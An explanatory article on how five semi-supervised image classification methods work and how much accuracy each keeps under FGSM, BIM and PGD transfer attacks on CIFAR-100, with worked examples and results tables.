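# How well semi-supervised image classifiers withstand adversarial perturbations

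## What is a semi-supervised classifier, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

A semi-supervised image classifier learns to sort pictures into classes from a small set of pictures that people have labelled with their class and a much larger set without labels. Labels are expensive, especially when only a doctor or another specialist can supply them, while unlabelled pictures usually cost little. Researchers have developed many semi-supervised training methods and compare them almost entirely by accuracy on ordinary test images.

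An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a classifier err. Classifiers can differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose to such changes. *Exploring Public Data Vulnerabilities in Semi-Supervised Learning Models through Gray-box Adversarial Attack* (Jo, Kim and Suh, 2024) tested classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. A classifier trained with the method Pseudo-Label got 63.5% of the unaltered images right, and one trained with SimMatch got 79.2%. The same attack, computed on another network and then applied to both, reduced their accuracy to 3.5% and 53.9%, widening the gap from about 16 points to about 50. Either the two training methods differ greatly in how well they resist perturbations, or this particular attack is unusually well matched to Pseudo-Label. Which explanation is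 right depends on how the training and the attack work.

### Learning from images without labels

Training adjusts a network's weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For a labelled image the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. Semi-supervised methods add a second term for the unlabelled images:

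total loss = labelled loss + λ × unlabelled loss

The weight λ sets how much the unlabelled images count, and at λ = 0 training is ordinary supervised training. Many methods raise λ during training. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) found this unnecessary for their method and kept λ at 1 in all their experiments on small images.

The methods differ mainly in the unlabelled term. This term compares the network's prediction with a target, which the network has to produce itself because the images have no labels. The simplest target is a pseudo-label, the class to which the network currently gives the highest probability, treated as if it were the true label. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the network learns to repeat the error, a problem called confirmation bias.

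Many methods therefore use a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, an image predicted to be a cat with confidence 0.97 gets the pseudo-label "cat". If the confidence is only 0.60, the image gets no pseudo-label and is left out of the loss for that step. Sohn and colleagues varied the threshold in a run with 250 labelled images. At 0.25, every unlabelled image passed, 6.4% of the pseudo-labels were wrong at the end of training, and the test error was also 6.4%. At 0.95, 98% of the images passed, the share of wrong pseudo-labels fell to 3.5%, and the test error fell to 4.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 further reduced the share of wrong pseudo-labels but excluded more images, and the test error rose to about 5%. These figures come from a single choice of labelled images, so the small differences between the high thresholds mean little.

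Consistency regularisation relies instead on the idea that a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat after a slight shift, so the network should give the same prediction for both versions. In its early form, the loss term for unlabelled images was the squared difference between the network's outputs for two randomly altered copies of one image, which can be computed without a label.

How heavily the copies are altered makes a difference. Weak augmentation makes mild random changes. In FixMatch (Sohn and colleagues), these are a mirror flip half the time, except for images of digits, and a shift of up to 12.5% of the image's width or height, which is four pixels in a 32-pixel image. Strong augmentation distorts the picture heavily. One common recipe, RandAugment, applies random operations from a list that includes changing the brightness, contrast or colour, rotating by up to 30 degrees,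 shearing, and inverting every pixel above some brightness. A further step then greys out a random square patch. Weak and strong augmentation work well together. The network labels the weakly altered copy, where its guess is more likely to be right, and is then trained to give the same answer on the strongly altered copy. *USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for semi-supervised methods, reports that ReMixMatch, FixMatch, FlexMatch and SimMatch all combine weak and strong augmentation in this way, and that Pseudo-Label does not.

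Three datasets recur in this work. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. SVHN contains single digits cropped from house numbers in Google Street View, also at 32 by 32 pixels, with 73,257 training and 26,032 test images according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*.

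All three come fully labelled, so researchers simulate a shortage of labels by hiding most of them. Adding unlabelled images to the training can greatly reduce error. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had a test error of 5.1%, compared with 39.1% for a network trained with the same strong augmentation on the same number of labels alone. With 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100, the errors were 22.6% and 32.6%.

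Wang and colleagues found, however, that unlabelled data did not consistently help when labels were very scarce. On STL-10, another photographic dataset, training on 40 labels alone gave an error of 26.0%, and adding pseudo-labelling gave 26.2%. They also left CIFAR-10 and SVHN out of their benchmark because the best methods already came close to fully supervised accuracy there. The methods still differ in accuracy on CIFAR-100, so it is more informative than CIFAR-10 for comparing them under attack too.

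### Changing an image within a bound

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Each number is stored in 8 bits as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most code then divides these values by 255 to scale them to the range 0 to 1.

An attack must be limited in how much it can change an image, because otherwise the attacker could swap in a different picture. The usual limit, epsilon (ε), caps the change to each value in the image. The images x′ for which |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i form a box around the original image x, called the l-infinity ball of radius ε. Jo and colleagues set ε to 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals eight grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues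 (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the same bound as ε = 8 because they use the 0 to 255 scale. Readers need the scale to interpret ε, and papers do not always make it easy to find.

The box is also a crude approximation of the changes a viewer would overlook. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel makes no difference to a person, but it falls outside the box because it changes pixel values along any sharp edge by far more than eight levels. Mądry and colleagues themselves call for broader notions of visual similarity.

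The simplest way to find a harmful point inside the box comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct class. Training computes how the loss changes with the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. FGSM instead holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value (the gradient ∇ₓL), and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, so every pixel value moves by the full ε. This takes one backward pass through the network.

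A case with three inputs shows the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier computes a score with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. For some picture of a cat the score is 0.3. The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third. With ε = 0.1 the score changes by

2 × (−0.1) + (−1) × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.35

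and ends at −0.05. The answer is now "dog". There are eight ways of moving three inputs by 0.1 up or down, and only this one flips the class, which is why a random change of the same size would most likely have done nothing. The drop equals ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × 3.5, so any ε below about 0.086 would have left the answer alone.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why images are so vulnerable. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score can move by ε × m × n, so the possible shift grows with the number of inputs even though the cap on each one stays the same. For a CIFAR image at ε = 8/255, the shift can reach about 96m. For a linear classifier, no point in the box does more damage than the one FGSM finds. On a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised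 the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, and only over short distances. The direction that raises the loss fastest at the original image may be a poor one by the time the step has covered the full ε. The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM):

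x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the clip operation keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues changed values by one grey level per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten at ε = 8. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, FGSM halved a strong classifier's accuracy at an ε of two levels, but accuracy fell little further until ε passed 32. BIM fooled the classifier more often over most of that range, with finer changes to the picture.

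Projected gradient descent (PGD), the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, has the same update:

x₀ = a random point in the ball,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For the l-infinity ball, this is the clipping used in BIM. Unlike BIM, PGD starts from a random point, so an attacker can run it several times and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss. PGD-10, the attack behind the figures of 3.5% and 53.9%, takes ten steps. Jo and colleagues used a step size of 2/255, so four steps in a constant direction are enough to reach the edge of the ball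 from the original image.

### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient in each of these formulas requires a network's weights. A white-box attack uses the weights of the target network. An attacker without access to them can run a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on a substitute network, called the surrogate, and submits the altered image to the target. Transfer attacks often work, because networks trained on similar data tend to misclassify the same altered images.

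How well a transfer attack works depends a great deal on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images, to produce a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. White-box PGD with seven steps reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced it to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy that had also had adversarial training, and only to 86.0% when computed on a copy trained on clean images alone. Both transfer attacks used the same target, bound and number of steps, so the 22-point difference came from the choice of surrogate.

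A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the target model. In Jo and colleagues' experiment, the attacker has the target's labelled training images but not its weights. The attacker trains a surrogate on those images, runs FGSM, BIM or PGD against it, and uses the resulting images to attack the target, which is called a transfer attack. Jo and colleagues consider this realistic especially for semi-supervised learning, because developers who cannot afford labels often take their labelled images from public datasets. That is plausible for research models, but a hospital that labels its own scans would be exposed to this attack only if the scans leaked.

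All these attacks alter images at test time, after training, whereas poisoning corrupts the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, also groups attacks by the stage at which they occur.

### Measuring what survives

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right, and attacked accuracy is the share it gets right under a specified attack. Retention is attacked accuracy divided by clean accuracy. In the example at the start, it is about 5% for Pseudo-Label and 68% for SimMatch. Retention adjusts for differences in clean accuracy between methods, but it can make a bad classifier look good. For example, a program that labels every image "apple" has 1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 100% retention under any attack.

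Robust accuracy is a stricter measure, defined as the share of test images that a classifier gets right at every point of the ball. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) split its complement, the robust risk, into two parts. The natural risk is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary risk is the share that it gets right but that some perturbation within ε would cause it to misclassify.

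Nobody can check every point of a box in 3,072 dimensions, so experiments report attacked accuracy instead of robust accuracy, though many papers, including that of Jo and colleagues, call the result "robust accuracy". Attacked accuracy can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, because a successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, while a failed attack may have missed one. On the hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 56.1% under white-box FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 45.8%. By the same reasoning, the robust accuracy of the Pseudo-Label classifier at ε = 8/255 is at most 3.5%, while that of the SimMatch classifier could, on the transferred attack alone, be anywhere between zero and 53.9%.

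## How do Pseudo-Label, ReMixMatch, FixMatch, FlexMatch and SimMatch use unlabelled images?

The five methods differ in how they turn the network's prediction for an unlabelled image into a target, and in how they alter the image before training the network to match that target.

It helps to follow one picture through all of them. Suppose an unlabelled photograph shows an otter, one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. At some point in training the network looks at a weakly altered copy and gives "otter" a probability of 0.90 and "beaver" the remaining 0.10. The cross-entropy between a target q and a prediction p is

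H(q, p) = −Σ q(c) ln p(c)

with the sum running over the classes c. A hard target puts all its probability on one class, as a true label does, and H then reduces to the loss for labelled images. A soft target spreads its probability over several classes.

### The network's own answer as the target

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) is the oldest and simplest of the five methods. It trains the network on every unlabelled image, with the image's pseudo-label as the target. The network recomputes the pseudo-labels at every weight update, so an image's label can change during training. For the otter picture, the hard target is "otter" and the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. Training lowers this loss by pushing the probability of 0.90 towards 1, which makes the network more confident in its existing prediction.

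Lee justifies the method by arguing that classes tend to form clusters, so a good boundary between two classes should run through a region with few images. If the boundary cuts through a cluster of otter images, many of them get undecided predictions, and the loss pushes the boundary away from them. Lee describes the method as equivalent to entropy regularisation, an older technique that penalises undecided predictions directly. Entropy is −Σ p(c) ln p(c), which is 0.33 for the otter picture. The two losses differ in value, but both reach zero only when one class has all the probability. In Lee's experiment on handwritten digits with 600 labels, adding pseudo-labels lowered the average entropy on unlabelled images from 0.035 to 0.007 and the test error from 8.6% to 5.0%.

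Many pseudo-labels are wrong early in training, so Lee gave the unlabelled loss a weight of zero for the first 100 passes through the data, then raised it steadily to 3 by pass 600 and kept it there. The original method has no confidence threshold, so an image with a top probability of 0.30 counts as much as one with 0.99. It also uses no image augmentation. The only random element in the main training phase is dropout, which switches off half of the network's hidden units at each update. The target and the prediction come from the same image, and the loss does not compare the network's predictions on two versions of it.

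Later versions of Pseudo-Label usually add a threshold. Sohn and colleagues describe the method with one, and Google's reimplementation, *Pseudo-label*, takes a threshold as a parameter. A threshold of 0.95 excludes the otter picture. The remaining images add little to training, because a top probability of at least 0.95 means a loss of at most −ln 0.95, or about 0.05.

That may be part of why Pseudo-Label does so poorly on photographs. In Sohn and colleagues' runs, it had a test error of 49.8% with 250 labels on CIFAR-10 and 36.2% with 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100. Networks trained on the labelled images alone with strong augmentation had lower errors, 39.1% and 32.6%, so on these two datasets distorting the labelled images helped more than Pseudo-Label's use of the unlabelled ones.

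### Distorted copies and blended images

ReMixMatch uses the network's prediction on a weakly altered copy of an image as the target for eight strongly altered copies. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (*ReMixMatch*, 2019) developed it from their earlier method, MixMatch, which averaged the network's predictions over two mildly altered copies and used the average as the target. When they tried stronger alterations in MixMatch, training failed to converge. They attributed this to disagreement between the predictions on strongly altered copies, which may make the average meaningless.

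Two corrections turn the prediction into a target. The first is distribution alignment, which counteracts a habit of predicting some classes too often. ReMixMatch keeps a running average of the network's predictions over the last 128 batches of unlabelled images. It multiplies each class probability by the ratio between the frequency of the class among the labelled images and its frequency in the running average, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

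q̃(c) ∝ q(c) × (labelled frequency of c) / (average prediction for c)

Suppose otters and beavers are the only classes and are equally common among the labelled images, but the network has lately given "otter" an average probability of 0.75. The otter picture's 0.90 for "otter" becomes 0.90 × 0.5/0.75 = 0.60, and its 0.10 for "beaver" becomes 0.10 × 0.5/0.25 = 0.20. Dividing both by their sum, 0.80, gives a target of 0.75 otter and 0.25 beaver.

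The second correction, sharpening, shifts the target further towards the most likely class. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales again. Berthelot and colleagues set T to 0.5, which squares each probability. The squares of 0.75 and 0.25 are 0.5625 and 0.0625, and rescaling them returns the target to 0.90 and 0.10. If the network's predictions had already been evenly balanced, alignment would have changed nothing and sharpening would have produced a target of 0.99 and 0.01.

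Berthelot and colleagues trace this pair of corrections to a 1992 paper by Bridle, Heading and MacKay, who proposed training a classifier to maximise the mutual information between its inputs and its outputs. That quantity equals

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

where H with a single argument is the entropy. The second term rewards confident predictions, as Pseudo-Label does. A network could satisfy it by calling every picture an otter with complete confidence. The first term rules that out, because the average prediction would then have an entropy of zero. Sharpening serves the second term and distribution alignment the first, although alignment steers the predictions towards the class frequencies in the labelled set, which need not be equal.

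Next comes mixup, a procedure that blends pairs of images together with their targets:

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂,  q′ = λq₁ + (1 − λ)q₂

ReMixMatch blends each image with a partner from a shuffled pool of labelled and unlabelled images. If it blends an otter with a truck and the mixing weight λ is 0.8, each pixel of the new image is 80% otter and 20% truck, and its target is split the same way. ReMixMatch draws λ at random for each pair from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so one of the two images usually dominates.

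One further task needs no class at all. ReMixMatch turns a strongly altered copy by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to say which of the four it was. To do this it has to recognise something about how objects normally stand in a picture. The complete loss is

loss = labelled, mixed + 1.5 × unlabelled, mixed + 0.5 × unlabelled, unmixed + 0.5 × rotation

The unmixed loss term in ReMixMatch trains the model to predict the target for one strongly augmented copy of the image, before that copy is blended with other images. ReMixMatch has no confidence threshold, so the otter picture counts in every loss term that uses unlabelled images. ReMixMatch also strongly augments the labelled images.

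Berthelot and colleagues removed components of ReMixMatch one at a time, using a single set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels. The full method had a test error of 5.9%. The error rose to 12.5% without strong augmentation and 29.4% without weak augmentation. Removing distribution alignment raised it by 1.3 points, and removing the rotation task by only 0.1. With 40 labels, however, training collapsed without the rotation task. The experiment is strong evidence that both kinds of augmentation help, but differences of a few tenths of a point on one set of labels could easily be due to chance. They did not test removing mixup.

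### A threshold for confidence

FixMatch drops most of this. Sohn and colleagues kept the pairing of a weak and a strong copy, went back to Lee's hard target, and used only those images on which the network is already confident. For one unlabelled image u, the loss is

1[max q ≥ 0.95] × H(q̂, p(strong copy of u))

where q is the prediction on the weak copy and q̂ the hard target for its top class. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each update uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones.

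The otter picture's 0.90 is below the 0.95 threshold, so FixMatch skips it in this update but checks it again each time it is sampled. Suppose that thousands of updates later the network gives "otter" 0.97 on the weak copy but only 0.40 on the strong copy, which is rotated and has a grey square over the animal's head. The loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. Pseudo-Label would have calculated the loss from the same prediction that supplied the label, giving −ln 0.97, or 0.03. FixMatch's loss is about thirty times larger because it applies the label to a copy that is harder to classify.

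Sohn and colleagues tested FixMatch's pairing of weak and strong augmentation on one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels by changing the augmentation of one copy at a time. When the target came from a strongly augmented copy, training diverged early. When it came from an unaltered copy, the network overfitted to its own guesses. When both copies had only weak augmentation, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. That last variant is nearly Pseudo-Label with a threshold, so the threshold achieves little by itself.

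A fixed threshold has a side effect. Few images pass it early on, and those that do come mostly from the easy classes, so the network keeps practising what it already knows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gave each class its own threshold to correct for this. They would have liked to set it by the network's accuracy on the class, but measuring that takes labelled images, which are scarce. They count confident predictions instead. Let σ(c) be the number of unlabelled images whose most recent prediction above 0.95 was class c. Then

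β(c) = σ(c) / max(largest σ of any class, number of images never yet above 0.95)

threshold(c) = 0.95 × β(c) / (2 − β(c))

Suppose that the best-learned class has 450 confident images, "otter" has 425, and fewer than 450 images in the whole collection have never passed 0.95. Then β for "otter" is 425/450, or 0.944, and its threshold is 0.95 × 0.944/1.056, or 0.85. The otter picture, with a confidence of 0.90, passes, and FlexMatch trains the strong copy towards "otter" as FixMatch would if the confidence had reached 0.95. The threshold falls steeply as β decreases, so a class with half as many confident images as the best one has a threshold of only 0.32.

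The second entry in the denominator is a warm-up device, and it has a large effect on CIFAR-100, which has about 50,000 unlabelled images, or 500 per class. While 5,000 of these images have never passed 0.95 confidence, a class with 450 confident images has a β of 0.09 and a threshold below 0.05, which almost any prediction exceeds. By this formula, the thresholds approach 0.95 only after about 99% of the images have passed it at least once. Until then, FlexMatch filters out very little. Zhang and colleagues intended this for the early phase, when they wanted the network to use most of the unlabelled images.

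FlexMatch learns much faster than FixMatch when labels are very scarce. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, it reached 94.3% accuracy after 200,000 updates, while FixMatch reached 56.4%. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, its final error was 39.9%, against 46.4% for FixMatch. But FlexMatch did worse on the house numbers of SVHN, where its error with 1,000 labels was 6.7%, against 2.0% for FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the formula treats rare classes as badly learned ones. Some digits occur less often than others in SVHN, so their counts never approach the largest count, their thresholds stay low, and wrong pseudo-labels keep getting through. FlexMatch therefore has a disadvantage in any comparison of the five methods on SVHN, whether or not the images are attacked.

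Zhang and colleagues also added class-wise thresholds to Pseudo-Label. This reduced its error on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels from 36.6% to 35.6%, which is more than 13 points higher than FixMatch's error. Better filtering of pseudo-labels therefore explains little of the gap between Pseudo-Label and the other methods. In *Rethinking Confidence Scores and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-Based SSL*, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) learn both the confidence score and the threshold, so the user can control how many pseudo-labels enter training and how good they are. They report higher accuracy when they add this to modern methods.

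### Resemblance to labelled images

When labels are few, class probabilities are unreliable, and a confidence threshold does not remove predictions that are confident but wrong. *SimMatch* (Zheng, You and colleagues, 2022) supplements the class probabilities with a second description of each image, its similarity to each labelled image.

For the resemblance, a second output of the network turns every image into an embedding, a short list of numbers that places similar images near each other. SimMatch stores the embedding of every labelled image along with its label and refreshes the store as the network changes. When an unlabelled image comes in, SimMatch computes the cosine similarity between its embedding and each stored one, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. It then converts the similarities into weights that sum to 1:

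w(i) = exp(sim(i)/0.1) / Σ exp(sim(k)/0.1)

Dividing by 0.1 makes the weights sensitive to small differences. A stored image whose similarity is higher by 0.1 gets 2.7 times the weight.

Suppose the store holds two otters and two beavers, and the weak copy of the otter picture gives the otters weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and the beavers 0.2 and 0.1. Added up by class, the resemblance is 0.7 to otters and 0.3 to beavers. SimMatch now uses each description to correct the other. The class target becomes

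0.9 × class probability + 0.1 × total weight of the class

which for "otter" is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.88. For the resemblance target, SimMatch multiplies the weight of each stored image by the probability that the network gives to that image's class, and rescales. The otters' weights rise to 0.68 and 0.27, while the beavers' fall to 0.03 and 0.02.

The network must then match both targets on the strong copy:

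loss = labelled + class loss (only if the class target exceeds 0.95) + resemblance loss (always)

The otter picture fails the test for the class loss. Even if all the resemblance weight had fallen on otters, its class target would have been only 0.91. FixMatch would not have used the picture at this step, but SimMatch still includes it in the resemblance loss, which requires its strongly altered copy to resemble the same stored images in the same proportions.

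SimMatch also applies distribution alignment to the class probabilities before these corrections. If the network had been predicting otters too rarely, alignment would raise the 0.90, but the picture could pass only if the new value were above 0.944. Even an image with a class probability of 1 passes only if more than half of the resemblance weight falls on stored labelled images of that class.

Zheng and colleagues tested the two corrections on ImageNet with 1% of the labels and a shortened training run. Accuracy was 61.7% with both corrections, 59.9% without the correction to the class target, and 52.3% without the correction to the resemblance target. The stored labels evidently contribute a lot to accuracy, at least with 13 per class. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, SimMatch had an error of 37.8%, against 48.9% for FixMatch.

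### The versions in the USB library

Jo and colleagues, who attacked all five methods, followed the settings of USB, a benchmark and code library in which Wang and colleagues implemented 14 semi-supervised methods. Several methods in the library share the same code for common ingredients, such as thresholding or distribution alignment. This makes comparisons fairer than they would be between five programs by five groups, but it also means that a method in the library can differ from the one in the original paper.

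Published descriptions of Pseudo-Label conflict on whether it uses a confidence threshold. Lee's original has none, and Wang and colleagues list none among its components. Zhang and colleagues, whose TorchSSL library preceded USB and shares several of its developers, used a threshold of 0.95 and said that their settings followed the original papers. Lee also used eight unlabelled images for every labelled image in an update, while Zhang and colleagues used one for Pseudo-Label and seven for FixMatch and FlexMatch. It is therefore unclear whether the Pseudo-Label classifier in the attack experiment would have trained on the otter picture or skipped it, and whether a threshold helps explain its weakness. None of the descriptions of Pseudo-Label includes strong augmentation.

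A smaller conflict concerns whether SimMatch uses soft or hard labels. Zheng and colleagues state that they use the soft class target without sharpening it or reducing it to the top class, but Wang and colleagues list SimMatch among the methods with hard labels.

Training can also start from different weights. USB's own image experiments use vision transformers pre-trained on other images, whereas the original papers trained convolutional networks from random weights on the CIFAR datasets. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues found that Pseudo-Label barely converged from random weights. With the pre-trained network, its error was 25.3% and SimMatch's was 16.8%.

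The five methods distort images at random and never train on worst-case perturbations, the changes to an image that would raise the loss most. The augmentation scheme in the original ReMixMatch even avoids the distortions that the network handles worst. For each kind of distortion, such as rotation or blurring, it divides the possible strengths into 17 levels and keeps a score of how well the network still recognises labelled images at each level. It then draws its training distortions only from levels with a high score. Sohn and colleagues tried replacing FixMatch's strong augmentation with adversarial noise, but the error with 250 CIFAR-10 labels was 32.3%, compared with 5.1% for the standard method.

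The table lists the components of each method as the original papers describe them. The last column gives the test error on clean CIFAR-100 images with 10,000 labels. Sohn and colleagues measured the first three figures, Zhang and colleagues the one for FlexMatch, and Zheng and colleagues the one for SimMatch. Zhang and colleagues reported the best result from any point in training, which makes FlexMatch's error look slightly lower. The order of the last four methods is therefore less certain than the gap between them and Pseudo-Label.

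| Method | Target | Confidence threshold | Image that must match the target | Other ingredients | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | Hard, top class | None in the original, 0.95 in some later versions | The same image | Weight of the unlabelled loss rises during training | 36.2% |
| ReMixMatch | Soft, sharpened | None | Eight strong copies, most of them blended | Distribution alignment, mixup, rotation task | 23.0% |
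| FixMatch | Hard, top class | 0.95 | One strong copy | None | 22.6% |
| FlexMatch | Hard, top class | Separate for each class, at most 0.95 | One strong copy | Warm-up of the thresholds | 21.9% |
| SimMatch | Soft, corrected by resemblance | 0.95 for the class loss, none for the resemblance loss | One strong copy | Distribution alignment, store of labelled images | 20.6% |

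## How much accuracy does each method keep under attack?

Jo and colleagues attacked all five methods with perturbations computed on one surrogate model. The Pseudo-Label classifier lost nearly all its accuracy, while the other four kept between 55% and 68% of their clean accuracy under attacks that take many small steps. The gap is very large for methods that researchers usually rank by a few points of test error, but it comes from a single experiment, so the details of the set-up matter.

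### One surrogate, five targets

The target models were trained on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labelled images (100 per class) for 500,000 updates, using the USB library's settings. The surrogate was a WRN-28-8, a wide residual network with 28 layers and eight times the basic number of channels in each. Jo and colleagues trained it on the same labelled images, without the unlabelled ones, and used it to compute FGSM, BIM, 10-step PGD and 100-step PGD attacks. For PGD, they set ε to 8/255 and the step size to 2/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They do not state ε for FGSM or BIM, but it was presumably the same. For a white-box comparison, they also computed FGSM attacks using each target's own weights.

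The paper does not specify which network the targets used in this comparison. Their clean accuracies suggest convolutional networks trained from random weights rather than USB's pre-trained transformers. All five accuracies are within about 1.2 points of the published results for such convolutional networks, whereas USB's pre-trained Pseudo-Label classifier, trained with far fewer labels, scored about 11 points higher than the one here. If so, the surrogate and the targets probably had the same or a very similar architecture, which favours the attacker.

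The table gives the accuracy of each target in percent.

| | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | FlexMatch | ReMixMatch | SimMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.50 | 77.25 | 78.08 | 78.19 | 79.24 |
| Transferred FGSM | 12.92 | 44.94 | 46.15 | 46.15 | 50.07 |
| Transferred BIM | 3.52 | 46.74 | 46.24 | 46.63 | 52.94 |
| Transferred PGD-10 | 3.49 | 47.60 | 47.12 | 46.94 | 53.93 |
| Transferred PGD-100 | 2.57 | 44.36 | 43.79 | 43.14 | 51.55 |
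| White-box FGSM | 8.78 | 23.28 | 20.22 | 27.33 | 39.33 |
| Retention under PGD-10 | 5.5 | 61.6 | 60.3 | 60.0 | 68.1 |

On the usual test set of 10,000 images, the SimMatch classifier labels 7,924 correctly without an attack and 5,393 under PGD-10. The Pseudo-Label classifier drops from 6,350 correct answers to 349.

SimMatch is the most accurate method under every attack, and Pseudo-Label is the least accurate. FixMatch, FlexMatch and ReMixMatch fall between them and are much harder to rank. Their accuracies are within 1.3 points of one another under each transferred attack, and their order changes between attacks. ReMixMatch, for example, ties for the highest accuracy of the three under FGSM but has the lowest under PGD-10. An accuracy near 47%, measured on 10,000 images, has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of test images alone, and retraining from a different random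 start would add more variation. The results under transferred attacks are therefore no reason to prefer any of these three methods to the others.

Going from FGSM's single step to the ten steps of PGD-10 cuts the Pseudo-Label classifier's accuracy from 12.9% to 3.5% but raises that of the other four by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Wang, Tu and colleagues describe a possible explanation in *Adversarial Attacks on Semi-Supervised Deep Neural Networks*: an attack with many steps can overfit the network on which it runs, so its perturbations transfer less well to other networks. If so, the later steps exploit fine details of the surrogate network that the Pseudo-Label classifier shares and the other four mostly do not. Overfitting cannot fully explain the results, though, because going from ten steps to a hundred lowers every classifier's accuracy, including by 2.4 to 3.8 points for those four.

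### Does clean accuracy predict attacked accuracy?

The methods with the lowest and highest clean accuracy also have the lowest and highest accuracy under attack, respectively. The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10 is 0.997, where 1 would mean that the five data points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Each extra percentage point of clean accuracy goes with about three more under attack. At first sight, this strongly suggests that whatever makes a classifier better on ordinary images also makes it harder to fool.

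Almost all of that correlation comes from Pseudo-Label, whose clean accuracy is 14 to 16 points below the others. The other four methods lie within two points of one another, so the five points behave much like two, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. If the attacked accuracies of those four had come out in the opposite order to their clean accuracies, with FixMatch getting the 53.93% and SimMatch the 46.94%, the rule would be false for all four, yet the correlation over the five methods would still be 0.97.

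Leaving out Pseudo-Label lowers the correlation to 0.81. With only four methods left, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, almost one time in five. Leaving out SimMatch as well changes the correlation to −0.99. Of the remaining three methods, FixMatch has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under PGD-10, while ReMixMatch has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest under PGD-10. This correlation is no more credible than the earlier 0.997, because the three methods differ by less than one point on either measure.

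The correlation also depends on the attack. Under white-box FGSM, it is 0.81 across all five methods, partly because FlexMatch, which has the third-highest clean accuracy, keeps less accuracy than FixMatch and ReMixMatch.

Jo and colleagues also attacked Pseudo-Label on two easier datasets, with 4,000 labels for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for SVHN:

| Pseudo-Label | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
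| Clean | 63.50 | 86.17 | 90.34 |
| Transferred FGSM | 12.92 | 23.72 | 28.52 |
| Transferred BIM | 3.52 | 2.25 | 14.35 |
| Transferred PGD-10 | 3.41 | 2.72 | 15.04 |
| Transferred PGD-100 | 2.73 | 1.84 | 13.24 |
| Retention under PGD-10 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 16.6 |

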